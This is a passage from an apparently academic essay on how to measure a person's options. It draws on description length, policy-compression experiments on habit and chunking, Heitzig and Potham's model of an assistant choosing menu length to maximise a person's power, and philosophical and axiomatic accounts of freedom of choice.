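The default can come from descriptions instead of past choices. In a language with a fixed set of terms and rules for combining them, the *description length* of a thing, *K*, is the length of its shortest description. When the language is a general-purpose programming language, *K* is called Kolmogorov complexity. An option with a description length of *K* bits can be given a default probability proportional to 2^(−*K*). If the owner has equally short names for 32 lunch places, each name takes 5 bits, so the park and the counter have the same cost.

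*LT^2C^2* (Romano, Sigman and Figueira, 2013) introduces a small language of this kind for sequences of 0s and 1s. It has two instructions, one to print a digit and one to repeat something a given number of times. On the paper's scale, the sequence 1001001001 has size 10 when written out in full and 4.5 when written as "100 three times, then 1". The shortest description it lists, "1, then 001 three times" with the two 0s written as a repeat, has size 3.8. A sequence nobody has produced can still have a short description if it has a pattern the language can express.

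Frequency and description length can also enter a single formula. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, model people who learn melodies by describing them with small programs, such as "go up three steps from D". The learner stores useful programs in a library and can use them as parts of new ones. The probability that the learner tries program π next is

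$$p(\pi)\;\propto\; n_{\text{loc}}(\pi)+\alpha_{\text{loc}}\,n_{\text{glob}}(\pi)+\alpha_{\text{loc}}\,\alpha_{\text{glob}}\,H(\pi).$$

The counts *n* record how often the learner has used the program, in the current melody and in earlier ones. *H* is the probability a basic grammar assigns to the program before any use, and is higher for simpler programs. The two α's set the weight given to earlier melodies and to the grammar.

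The owner's lunches need only one count, so the formula reduces to *n* + α*H*. With *H* at 1/32 for each place and α at 10, the park takes about 9.7 bits and the counter about 0.4. If she eats the same lunches in the same proportions for ten years, the park rises to about 13 bits. She still understands parks just as well, and the extra 3.3 bits come entirely from the lunches she has eaten at the counter and in the café.

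Description length also depends on a person's history, through the concepts they have learned. In Zhou and colleagues' model, a new melody has a shorter description if it shares a program with the library. But further uses of an old program don't make the new melody describable.

### The invariance theorem and short options

Description length seems to depend on an arbitrary choice of language. The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*, which, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. For any two universal languages, meaning languages that can express every possible computation, there is a constant *c* such that

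$$|K_1(s)-K_2(s)|\le c \quad\text{for every } s.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for the second language, written in the first. Putting this interpreter in front of a description of *s* in the second language gives a description of *s* in the first. So *K*₁ exceeds *K*₂ by at most the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on *s*. The same argument works with the languages swapped.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) notes that the constant bounding the difference in description length between LISP and Python may be large, but becomes irrelevant once the strings are long enough. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and a difference of hundreds of bits is negligible for a string of a million bits.

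The owner's options are much shorter than that. Her totals by category took 19 bits through the menus before she learned the command and 5 afterwards, and a constant in the hundreds is far larger than either figure. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that *c* can be arbitrarily large and so matters a great deal for short strings. Romano and his co-authors call this "a fundamental problem" for sequences as short as theirs, since for any given sequence there is some language in which it is the simplest of all. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) imagines the reverse case, a universal machine built to produce rows of zeros very rarely, so that a row of zeros counts as the most complex string of its length.

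Those languages are contrived, but ordinary people's vocabularies can reverse a ranking too. Suppose the owner holds a "window sale" every January, with six steps that she knows by heart. It is one of 16 procedures she can name, so specifying it takes her 4 bits. Finding the totals through the menus takes her 18 bits, not counting the choice of mode. Her accountant can name "total by group" among 16 procedures of his own, also for 4 bits, but he would need the window sale spelled out in six steps of 3 bits each, or 18 bits. The sale therefore takes 14 fewer bits than the totals for the owner and 14 more for the accountant, a reversal the theorem easily allows.

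The theorem may not apply to people. Romano and colleagues deliberately made their language less than universal, partly because a universal language can express patterns that people cannot see. For example, the first 40 binary digits of π look random to almost everyone, although a program for computing π generates them. In a limited language, some things may have no description, and then no constant bounds the difference in description length between that language and a richer one.

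### Finding out what vocabulary a person has

An observer who measures the owner's options in the observer's vocabulary ranks them by what is easy for the observer. The accountant, for instance, would report that totals are easy. Measuring what is easy for the owner requires the owner's vocabulary, and she can't simply list it, just as the typists couldn't label the keys on a blank keyboard.

The observer can try to infer it from behaviour. Romano and colleagues asked 38 people to press left and right arrows at random 120 times. A predictor based on the researchers' language guessed the next press correctly about 56 per cent of the time. When they adjusted the weights of the instructions "print" and "repeat" to each person, the figure rose to about 58 per cent. They fitted the weights on the first 80 presses of a sequence and tested them on the last 80, so 40 presses were used for both. The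 same procedure did not significantly improve predictions for computer-generated random sequences. The result suggests that people differ in stable ways, but the effect is small, and the fitting left everyone with the same two instructions.

Zhou and colleagues went further and inferred a separate library for each of 96 participants from how they recalled melodies, then used it to predict how that person would continue a melody. Their model predicted the continuations better than the alternatives did, but its predicted error rates correlated with the actual ones at only 0.23 across participants. A shop owner's concepts must be much harder to infer than the patterns in a few melodies.

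Inferring a person's abstractions from her behaviour also makes frequency of use matter again, because an observer who relies on the record of her behaviour will tend to miss a concept she has never had occasion to use. Asking her helps with concepts she can report, such as "park", but not with skills like typing.

### What it means to fit existing abstractions

An option "fits existing abstractions" if it is expressible, meaning that the person can describe it briefly with concepts and chunks they already have. Lunch in the park fits, even though the person has never had it. A backflip also fits, at least as a goal, but the legal claim doesn't.

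Fit is a matter of degree, because people can build new concepts out of old ones. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) examines the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that most of what psychologists call concept learning only changes a person's beliefs. For Fodor, the clearest case of learning a concept would be gaining a new primitive, a concept not composed of others, and he seems undecided about whether new combinations count. The owner already has "category", "amount" and "add up", so she can say what she wants from her spreadsheet without any new primitive, but she lacks a short description of how to get it. A measure of fit therefore has to specify whether it describes the result or the steps, since her totals seem to have a low cost if it describes the result and a high cost if it describes the steps.

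If the measure uses expressibility instead of frequency, it loses the support of Genewein and Braun's result that the default with the lowest average cost matches a person's own frequencies. The owner's actual lunches average about 0.7 bits under the frequency default and 5 bits under the default based on names. The frequency default is better for modeling how little effort her routine takes.

The two defaults also respond differently to what happens to her. If she eats at the counter every day for another year, a frequency default raises the cost of the café and the park, whereas an expressibility default leaves their costs unchanged as long as she remembers what they are. If she learns "total by group", an expressibility default immediately lowers the cost of hours by employee and spending by month, while a frequency default over complete tasks keeps the cost of each high until she has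 done it a few times.

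## Evidence that people choose more cheaply through what they already know

A person's choices use the fewest bits on average when her default matches how often she takes each action. People who are short of bits should therefore drift towards whatever they do most often, even in situations where it gains them nothing. Psychologists have tested this mainly by having people press keys in response to pictures. They call a person's rule for matching actions to situations a *policy*, and the mutual information between situations and actions, *I*(*W*;*A*), the *policy complexity*. Policy complexity is zero for someone who presses the same key whatever the picture, and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for someone who presses a different key for each of three equally common pictures.

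### Three pictures and three keys

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. On each trial, a participant saw one of three pictures and usually had two seconds to press one of three keys. The screen then showed whether the press was correct, and correct presses earned money. Participants had to learn by trial and error which key went with which picture. Each person did three tasks, each with a control block for comparison.

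In one task, a picture appeared three times as often as either of the other two, so participants pressed its best key most often. Each rarer picture had two inferior keys, one of which was this common key, and both were equally likely to earn a reward. When participants chose an inferior key for a rarer picture, they pressed the common key more often than the other, by an average of 0.25 standard deviations for one picture and 0.15 for the other. If the differences between participants follow a bell curve, about 60 and 56 per cent of people leaned towards the common key, where 50 per cent would mean no bias. Participants showed no such preference in a control block where all three pictures were equally frequent.

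The bias was stronger when Lai and Gershman made one key common by making it correct for all three pictures. Two of the pictures also had a second correct key, and for those pictures both keys were always rewarded. Participants preferred the shared key to the equally good alternative by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. Pressing only the shared key would have earned every point with a policy complexity of zero, which is optimal at any penalty per bit. Participants moved only partway toward this policy, with a policy complexity 0.20 standard deviations lower than in the control block, though they first had to discover that one key worked for every picture.

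Among participants with low policy complexity, who used few bits, those with a stronger bias toward a frequent action also gained more reward relative to the control block. The correlation was 0.32 when one picture was more frequent and 0.79 when the pictures shared a key. Among participants with high policy complexity, the bias had no detectable relation to the gain.

Lai and Gershman compared their model with two rivals. One combines the Boltzmann rule with ordinary learning from reward, and the other adds a limited working memory that runs alongside this slower learning. Both treat each picture separately, so they predict that people will press two equally rewarding keys equally often, but people didn't do this. The experiment was less informative about which version of the compression model is right, because many versions fitted almost equally well. The versions differ in whether β stays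 fixed or adjusts to a limit on bits, to a target reward or to both. Lai and Gershman preferred the version in which β adjusts to both, mainly because its simulated learning curves looked most like the real ones.

Most participants also earned less than the maximum possible for the bits they used, so something besides compression was affecting their choices. Lai and Gershman mention motor habits and carry-over between trials as possible causes, but their design doesn't separate these from the bias they were looking for.

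### Response times and deadlines

If bits take time to process, a rare action should be slower than a common one even when the person knows both perfectly well. Lai and Gershman modelled the response time (RT) on each trial as

$$\log \mathrm{RT}=\log\!\left[t_0+b_1\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{P(a)}+b_2H\right]+\varepsilon .$$

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the person presses key *a* for picture *s*, and *P*(*a*) is the key's share of all her presses. These correspond to *p*(*a*|*w*) and *p*₀(*a*) in the earlier formulas, so the logarithm of their ratio is the information cost of the press. *H* measures how undecided she still is about that picture, *t*₀ is the time not spent deciding, and ε is noise.

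Suppose a participant always answers correctly in the block where one picture appears on 60 per cent of trials and the other two on 20 per cent each. The common key takes log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.74 bits, and each rare key takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. *H* is zero for all three keys because she is never in doubt. The model therefore predicts slower presses for the rare keys only because she uses them less.

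Participants with higher policy complexity did respond more slowly. The correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.67 across the blocks, whereas both rival models predicted a negative relationship. Careful people being both slower and more accurate could also explain this correlation. The remaining task helps address that possibility because the researchers changed the time limit themselves.

Two of the three pictures in that task shared a correct key, and participants had either two seconds or one to respond. Under the shorter limit, policy complexity fell by 0.50 standard deviations and average reward by 0.49. Participants also pressed the shared key more often for the third picture, which had a different correct key (by 0.32 standard deviations), but made no detectably greater use of the second-best key for the other two. So they fell back specifically on the key they had been pressing most. This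 seems to me the most persuasive result in the study, because it shows which mistakes became more common, whereas haste alone could explain a general rise in mistakes.

Memory load may have a similar effect. Lai and Gershman reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 40 participants had to remember varying numbers of pictures. The bias towards common keys grew slightly with more pictures, but not steadily, and the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

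Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that a quadratic penalty on policy complexity fitted the experimental data best, whereas the basic formula applies a constant penalty of 1/β per bit. If the quadratic penalty is one unit for one bit, it is four units for two bits, so the second bit adds three times as much as the first. A constant penalty per bit would be a reasonable approximation only over a small range of complexity.

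A harder problem in measuring options is telling whether participants were unable to use more bits or merely unwilling. Each person's policy complexity was moderately consistent across Lai and Gershman's tasks, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. That consistency could reflect a fixed limit on the person's capacity or how much effort the person thought an online experiment deserved, and we can't tell which from the study. If a participant would have managed another half a bit for a larger bonus, an estimate based on her key presses is too low.

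### Considering fewer actions

A person can keep three keys in mind at once, but the shop owner's spreadsheet has hundreds of commands, and she presumably never considers most of them. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) adds a consideration set to the model for such cases. The simulated agent first draws a limited number of actions, then finds the best policy it can using only those. A set of *N* actions allows at most log₂ *N* bits of policy complexity, so an agent that considers four actions can never use more than two bits, even if it has capacity for more.

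Liu and Gershman compared ways of choosing a small set of actions by simulating a problem with 16 situations and 32 actions, with a random payoff for each combination. One method drew actions at random, and another favoured actions with high average payoffs across all situations. They also included an ideal benchmark that was given how often the optimal policy would use each action. When the set was small and the policy simple, favouring generally good actions came closer to the benchmark than drawing at random. This is because an agent that can use almost no bits of information about its situation has to do nearly the same thing everywhere, so it matters a great deal whether its set contains the action with the best average.

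This advantage shrank as the policy became more complex, because an action's average value is then a worse guide to its value in a particular situation. It also vanished when the simulated agent used a statistical method that corrects for having drawn some actions more readily than others. The result therefore depends on how the agent uses the set of actions it has drawn, and doesn't show that thinking of generally good actions is always sensible.

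Liu and Gershman then ran an experiment with six pictures and seven keys. Each picture had one correct number key, which earned 1 point, while any other number key lost 0.18. The seventh key was safe and earned 0.2 points for every picture. It is somewhat like the owner's calculator, which is seldom the best tool for a job but always works. Missing the deadline lost 1 point. Someone who ignored the pictures could earn 0.2 points per trial with the safe key, but only about 0.02 by pressing the same number key every time. A perfect player would earn 1 point per trial, using log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

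The researchers recruited 101 people and excluded 26 who had missed the deadline at least 20 times. The remaining 75 each did 96 trials with a deadline of half a second, 96 with one second and 96 with two. The researchers showed participants the correct pairs of pictures and keys before practice and again before the first test block, so the main difficulty was producing the answers in time.

With longer deadlines, participants used more bits and a wider range of keys, pressed the safe key less and earned more. Policy complexity and the number of different keys had a correlation of 0.67. Part of this is arithmetic, because using few keys puts a cap on the bits. Liu and Gershman checked whether people's policy complexity was simply spread evenly below the cap, and for people who used two, three, six or seven keys it was not. (For four or five keys they couldn't rule it out.)

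Most participants earned close to the maximum possible for their policy complexity, and the number of keys they used accounted for some of the shortfall. But 13 of the 75 did much worse, averaging no more than 0.15 points per trial, less than they would have earned by always pressing the safe key. They used six or seven keys but matched them poorly to the pictures. Liu and Gershman suspect that these participants misjudged how many points each key gave, and simulations with noisy payoffs produced similar results. The main findings held when the researchers excluded these participants.

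The model assumes that people first limit which actions they consider and then simplify how they match them to situations. The experiment doesn't establish that order, because it recorded which keys people pressed, and someone may well have considered a key and rejected it. There is also only weak evidence that considering an extra action takes effort of its own. Once the analysis took policy complexity into account, the number of keys had a small effect on response time, and the effect lost statistical significance when Liu and Gershman changed the threshold for counting a key as used.

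### Sequences stored as one action

In the experiments described so far, each press is a separate choice. The owner's chunk for totalling sales saves bits because, once she has started it, she can tell each step from the one before. *Policy compression*, a doctoral thesis (Lai, 2024), extends the theory to this case by calculating how many bits an action takes given further information, which can include what the person has just done.

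Suppose, for example, that there are four equally common pictures, each with its own key. A perfect policy takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits per press. Now suppose the pictures come in fixed pairs, with picture 2 always following picture 1 and picture 4 always following picture 3, and the pairs appear in random order. The person needs one bit to choose the first key of each pair. The key she just pressed then determines the next one, so she needs no further information from the screen. She averages half a bit per press instead of two and still gets every answer right.

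Relying on a common key usually means making some mistakes. Lai argues that chunking, by contrast, lowers policy complexity without giving up reward, and reports experiments in which people used chunks this way when events followed a regular order. The Gershman Lab, where much of this work began, lists *Action chunking as conditional policy compression*, by Lai, Huang and Gershman, as a 2025 publication. The result fits the theory's account of the owner's stored procedure quite well, but it holds only while events keep occurring in the order the chunk was built for.

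A stored sequence might help with planning as well as with carrying out a plan. Éltető and Dayan (2023), in *Habits of Mind*, tested this idea on a computer program, with no human participants. The program searched for ways to fill a silhouette with four building blocks, as in a tangram puzzle. In some puzzles, the same two or three blocks always appeared joined in the same way. The program kept track of which placements had followed which in its earlier solutions. It could then favour familiar next moves and try a whole familiar sequence as if it were one move.

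After 19 practice puzzles, Éltető and Dayan cut the number of positions each program could examine from 50 to 12, then 8, 5 and 1. On silhouettes that contained the familiar group of blocks, the cuts reduced performance less for the program with stored sequences than for a standard planner. By placing three blocks at once, the program could solve a four-move puzzle in two moves. On silhouettes without the familiar group, the two programs did about equally well.

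The silhouettes were new, so the program was reusing old sequences in positions it had never seen. This is closer to the owner applying "total by group" to a new spreadsheet than repeating an old answer would be. But the simulation shows only that reuse can save search. Éltető and Dayan say that experiments must still establish whether people plan this way. They cite earlier work in which people solving a planning problem became increasingly likely to repeat previous sequences, or pieces of them, even though these might not be the best.

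*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from the brain. But finding that people reuse a strategy doesn't by itself show that reuse is easier for them. That would also require measuring the time or effort saved.

### Subgoals on a map

People can also make a problem easier by breaking it into parts they know how to handle. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone going from work to the post office. She rarely makes that trip, but the route passes a café where she sometimes stops before work, so she can head for the café first and plan the rest from there.

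Their theory counts planning time instead of bits. For a trip from *s* to a subgoal *z*, the value is

$$R(s,z)=\sum_{\pi,t}P(\pi,t\mid s,z)\,\big[-|\pi|-t\big],$$

where π now stands for a route, |π| for its length and *t* for the time the search takes. A good set of subgoals has the highest total value, averaged over all the trips a person might need to make. Subgoals don't always help. When Correa and colleagues placed one halfway across a simple grid, it shortened two systematic kinds of search but lengthened a random walk, which would often have reached the goal without passing through the middle.

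The researchers compared theories of subgoal choice on all 11,117 connected networks of eight points, without human participants. In one version of the planning-time theory, the planner searches one step ahead, then two, and so on, starting again each time. They found that this version predicts much the same subgoals as a simple rule: pick the points that lie on the largest number of shortest routes.

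The behavioural study used 30 of these networks. Of the 952 people who finished, the researchers kept the 806 who had navigated reasonably efficiently. Participants first made 30 trips from one point to another, with short extra trips in between. The points were placed randomly on a circle, and during a trip the screen showed only the links from the current point, so people couldn't read the route off the map. The researchers then asked which points they would visit or set as subgoals on ten trips. The scores below measure how much better each account predicted answers to the direct question about subgoals than random choice did.

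| Account of which points people choose | Improvement over random choice (χ²) |
|---|---|
| Points on the most shortest routes | 5,598 |
| Shortest routes and least planning time, with step-by-step deepening | 5,183 |
| Shortest description of all the solutions | 3,930 |
| Points the person had visited most often | 3,223 |

The experiment in the bottom row tests frequency directly. In early trials, the best subgoals were also the points people had visited most, so the researchers added the short extra trips to separate the two. The network's layout then predicted people's subgoals much better than their past visits did. People had evidently learned something about the network's structure beyond how often they had visited each point.

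The row above it covers an account close to description length, in which people divide up a task so that they can describe its solutions as briefly as possible. This account did worse than the one based on planning time. Some of the gap may come from a technical choice, since the account divides the network into regions and Correa and colleagues had to decide which border points counted as subgoals. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that a count of bits captures everything that makes a plan easy.

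The evidence that subgoals save effort is weaker. Participants who named subgoals more often tended to take shorter routes (correlation −0.29), but they did not finish their trips any faster (0.01). Better navigators may simply be more inclined to set subgoals. Participants also reported their subgoals only after the trips had ended, and the instructions had suggested that subgoals might help.

### Keys, concepts and options

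The experiments with pictures and keys provide decent evidence for a default based on frequency. They provide very little evidence about one based on concepts, because all the keys were about equally easy to describe. Participants had pressed the common key more often, but they had no richer idea of it than of the others. The results therefore help explain why the owner finds it easy to choose the counter for lunch, but they don't show whether she finds it hard to choose the park, which she understands perfectly well but has never visited.

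The network study comes closer to testing the role of concepts, since people chose subgoals by structure. So does Zhou and colleagues' work on melodies, in which a library of patterns inferred for each person helped to predict how that person would continue a new tune. But none of the experiments above keeps practice equal and varies only the concept, as a direct test would. For example, two groups of shop owners could rehearse the same keystrokes equally often, while only one group learns what "total by group" means. If the concept itself reduces effort, that group should be quicker at finding hours by employee, which neither group has tried before.

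The tasks are also small. A perfect player never needs more than about 1.6 bits in Lai and Gershman's tasks, or 2.6 in Liu and Gershman's experiment, which took people 27 minutes on average. The owner's route through the menus takes 19 bits, and her habits go back years. The same formula may hold at that scale, but if the cost rises faster than the number of bits, as Liu and colleagues found, extending a straight line from these tasks would underestimate it.

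Lai and Gershman's theory assumes that people generally prefer simpler policies, which use fewer bits, but they acknowledge some evidence that people prefer more complex ones in certain situations, such as games without an explicit reward. They suggest that complexity can be attractive in itself because it gives people more control. Someone playing for fun may have much more reason to explore what the other keys do than someone paid per correct press.

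Even a perfect measure of how hard each option is to use would not settle how to count a person's options. In Liu and Gershman's half-second block, a participant who kept pressing the safe key had six other keys in front of her, and the researchers had shown her what each was for. One could say that she had seven options and took the easy one, or that at that speed she really had only one or two. Her response times fit both descriptions. The choice between them depends on whether an option should count for less because a person would struggle to use it in the time available.

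## The argument for charging less, premise by premise

If existing concepts make some choices easier, a measure of options can either reflect this or ignore it. The argument for reflecting it has three premises:

1. A measure of a person's options should count what the person can effectively bring about.
2. An option that the person cannot find or specify at reasonable cost is not effectively available.
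3. That cost is lower for options the person can express in their existing repertoire.

The conclusion is that a measure should charge less for those options.

As worded, this doesn't quite follow, because the premise about reasonable cost sorts options into available and unavailable, whereas a charge in bits comes in degrees. One can repair the argument by saying that an option becomes less available as it gets harder to find or specify. "Cost" also has to mean the same thing throughout. Time and trouble keep the shop owner from getting her totals, but the theory measures cost in bits. The two measures can diverge, because feedback from the program shortens her search without reducing the number of bits.

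The claim that expressible options cost less also needs evidence. Deriving the default from description lengths would make it true by definition, but then it would not be a claim about effort. The experiments with pictures and keys support it mainly for options a person has chosen often, not for untried options that fit the person's concepts.

### How many items to put on a menu

The clearest mathematical support for the argument comes from a result about menus. Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant that decides how many items, *k*, to offer a person. Each item leads to a different result, and the person wants exactly one of them. The person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with a value of 1 for the wanted result and 0 for every other. The wanted item then has a weight of *e*^β and each of the others a weight of 1, so the chance of picking the right one is

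$$C=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}.$$

All *k* results are possible goals, and each has this same chance. If delay doesn't matter, the person's power is

$$I(k)=\log_2\!\big(k\,C^{\zeta}\big)=\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2 e^{\beta}-\zeta\log_2\!\big(e^{\beta}+k-1\big).$$

A longer menu adds goals, which raises the first term, but it also gives the person more ways to go wrong, which increases the amount subtracted at the end. To find the best length, treat *k* as a continuous number and set the derivative to zero:

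$$\frac{1}{k}=\frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta}+k-1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k^{*}=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

Adding an item helps while *k* is below this value and hurts once *k* is above it. With ζ = 2 the peak is at *e*^β − 1, which is about 6 items at β = 2 and about 19 at β = 3. The table compares the power measure with empowerment, which doesn't account for the person's errors, for someone with β = 2.

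| Items on the menu | Empowerment (bits) | Chance of getting what she wants | Power at ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 41 | 5.36 | 16% | about 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.7% | −4.25 |

Empowerment rises by one bit each time the menu doubles, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding items forever. A menu of 41 items scores no higher for this person on the power measure than having no choice.

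Even at the peak, though, with six items, she fails to get what she wants two times in five. With ζ = 2, the success rate at the peak is never much above half unless β is small. A larger ζ makes the best menu shorter and more reliable. At ζ = 3 and β = 2, the best menu has three items, and she gets the right one 79 per cent of the time. As ζ falls towards 1, the best length grows without limit. So the result depends on the judgment that reliability matters, as well as on people making mistakes.

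It also depends on a rather crude model of mistakes. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person is equally likely to pick any of the unwanted items, and the order of the list makes no difference. But people can find one name among a hundred thousand in an alphabetical directory because they can use an abstraction they already know, the alphabet.

A flat menu of 36 items gives a person with β = 2 only 0.13 bits of power. If the items are sorted into six groups of six, and she understands the group names and chooses at each of the two steps with the same β, her chance of success is 0.60 × 0.60, or about 36 per cent, and her power rises to 2.19 bits. If the group names mean nothing to her, she has to guess the group. Her chance then falls to about 10 per cent and her power to −1.49 bits, well below the flat list. The same grouping therefore helps a person who has the abstractions and harms one who doesn't.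 Counting the items doesn't measure this difference, because there are 36 in every case.

Heitzig and Potham's menu gives every item the same starting probability. If the person instead has a default distribution, as in the theory of selection cost, the same calculation gives an option with a selection cost of *c* bits a chance of

$$C=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+2^{c}-1}.$$

Choosing an option that takes *c* bits is as hard as picking one item from a menu of 2^*c* equal ones. The owner's totals took 19 bits before she learned the command, equivalent to a menu of about half a million items. Afterwards they took 5 bits, equivalent to a menu of 32. At β = 3, learning the command raises her chance of choosing the totals from about 1 in 26,000 to 39 per cent.

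In this version, the capability *C* already reflects the difficulty of an unfamiliar option, so subtracting bits from the option's value as well would count that difficulty twice. How much an unfamiliar option loses also depends on the model of the person. Heitzig and Potham sketch a model in which a person sometimes acts from habit and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann rule with no pull from habit. An unfamiliar option would lose much less under that model, because habit interferes only some of the time.

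### Whether an unused freedom counts

The menu result assumes that options matter because people can succeed at using them. Not everyone accepts this, but the economist Amartya Sen does. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) quotes his example of going home from the office. In one case he may hop home on one leg but not walk, and in the other he may walk but not hop. He has one way home in each case, yet he thinks it absurd to say that he has as much "effective freedom" when he has to hop.

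The example shows that the number of options isn't all that matters, but it doesn't show that ignorance reduces a person's options, since Sen knows how to hop and simply dislikes it. That step requires his broader capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) lists Sen among the philosophers who identify freedom with ability. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a locked door, an illness or a gap in her knowledge keeps the owner from her totals. Heitzig and Potham say the capability approach inspired their measure.

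Defenders of *negative liberty* understand freedom as the absence of obstacles, and many of them count only obstacles that other people create. Nobody prevents the owner from typing the command, so she is free to type it, even if she never does. Hillel Steiner's version is particularly strict: a person is unfree to do something only if someone else has made it physically impossible. On his view, a robber who threatens to kill his victim leaves the victim free to refuse, although the robber may then take away many freedoms by carrying out the threat. Someone who accepts this is unlikely to think that an unread manual makes the owner less free.

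People can object to a restriction even when they couldn't have done the thing anyway, which is one reason to care about unused freedoms. The encyclopedia suggests that they can object because not constraining people is part of respecting them. That would explain why the owner could reasonably resent losing her right to contest a tax assessment, even though she had never heard of the right.

Negative liberty can be measured, at least in principle. Carter (1999), in *A measure of freedom*, points out that liberals who talk of increasing or equalising freedom assume that people can have more or less of it. According to the encyclopedia, he handles the law by counting combinations of actions. A ban on an act may not stop people from committing it, but it stops them from both committing it and doing everything that a prison sentence would rule out.

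If limits of time counted as obstacles, counting combinations of actions would capture part of the owner's problem. Working out the totals on a calculator takes an afternoon, so she can't also spend that afternoon at the wholesaler's. But she could type the twenty characters of the command she doesn't know and still do almost everything else she might do that day. Counting combinations therefore reflects the slowness of the calculator but not her ignorance of the command. A defender of negative liberty would consider this correct, because the measure is meant to describe her circumstances and not her mind.

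### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists have reached a similar position from axioms. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ask how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, and impose three conditions:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
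- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them ranks higher.

They prove that for finite sets these conditions, together with consistent (transitive) rankings, leave only one possible method, which is to count the options.

The proof builds larger sets out of smaller ones. Take four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The sets {*b*} and {*c*} tie, so adding *a* to both makes {*a*, *b*} tie with {*a*, *c*}. The sets {*a*} and {*d*} also tie, so adding *c* to both makes {*a*, *c*} tie with {*c*, *d*}. Therefore {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} tie, although they share no options. Repeating the step shows that all sets of three tie with one another, then all sets of four, and so on. The condition about two options ensures that a larger set always ranks above a smaller one.

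None of the conditions refers to the person choosing, so they leave no place for a selection cost. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the result a "naive principle", and one can read their theorem as a reason to look for the faulty condition. Sen's example of hopping home is an objection to treating all single options as equal.

The menu result conflicts with a different condition, the one about adding the same option to two sets. For the person with β = 2, a six-item menu (1.094 bits) ranks above a five-item menu (1.074 bits). Adding one more item to each reverses the order, because seven items give 1.092 bits and six give 1.094. The condition assumes that a new option leaves the old ones as easy to get as before, as it would for a person who never makes mistakes. But this person has to find what she wants in a longer list, so the old options become harder to get. Anyone who accepts the premise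 about effective options therefore has a principled reason to reject the condition while still accepting that the theorem is correct.

Robert Sugden and Peter Jones take a position in between. On their account, as Barberà and colleagues describe it, an option is significant if some reasonable person in the agent's position would prefer it to everything else in the set, even if the agent would not. Adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged.

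These two principles conflict with the condition that all single options are equal. If every reasonable person prefers walking home to hopping, walking is significant, so {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}. If all single options are equal, {hop} offers as much freedom as {walk}. Hopping is insignificant, so {walk} offers as much freedom as {walk, hop}. The set {walk, hop} would then offer both more freedom than {hop} and the same amount. At least one of these assumptions must be dropped, and Jones and Sugden's theorem doesn't show which.

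A measure could adapt Jones and Sugden's device and set the charge by the repertoire of a reasonable shopkeeper instead of the owner's. "Total by group" would then count as cheap if most shopkeepers know it, even though she doesn't. Like their proposal, this leaves open who counts as reasonable, and it would also be a poor guide to what she can do this afternoon.

### Asking someone who knows

The premise that an option is unavailable if a person can't find or specify it fails when the person can ask for help. A patient can have a heart operation without being able to describe any of its steps. The owner can get her totals by asking her nephew.

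Heitzig and Potham describe a formal version of this. An assistant has *k* buttons, labels each one with a course of action that it commits to follow, and lets the person press one. The person doesn't have to work out the steps, so the capability for each goal becomes the best that any button can offer:

$$C_g=\max_{i=1,\dots,k} C_g(\text{button } i).$$

To choose the buttons, the assistant can start with *k* random goals, one for each button. It assigns every other possible goal to the button that serves it best, works out the best course of action for each group, and repeats both steps until little changes. With four buttons, the person might get four broad kinds of help that together cover most of what she could want.

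This means the owner doesn't have to specify a method, but she still has to choose a label. Heitzig and Potham assume for this example that she does so perfectly. A real person might read "pivot by category" on a button and not know that it would give her the totals. If the button read "how much did each kind of toy bring in?", she would know at once. Delegation requires a person to express the result she wants instead of the steps to get it. This is much easier for the owner, because she has the concepts to say what she wants.

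Advice helps much less when people don't know there is anything to ask for, and the adults in Sandefur's survey rarely saw their problems as legal ones. A weaker version of the premise survives, namely that an option is hard to get if the person has no easy route to it, even through advice. The charge should then be that of the easiest route, which for many options would be far lower than the charge for specifying the steps alone.

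Help from others can also disappear. If the nephew moves abroad, the owner loses her totals, but she would keep a command she had learned herself. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant's model of the world include a small chance, at each step, that the assistant stops working. They also consider including the possibility that it might become corrupted and start to reduce people's power. Either assumption would lower the value of options that exist only through the assistant, by an amount that depends on the assumed failure rate, which someone has to choose.

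### When deprivation narrows a person's concepts

People don't acquire their repertoires under fair conditions. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster describes *adaptive preferences*, in which people come to want only what they can get, without intending or noticing the change.

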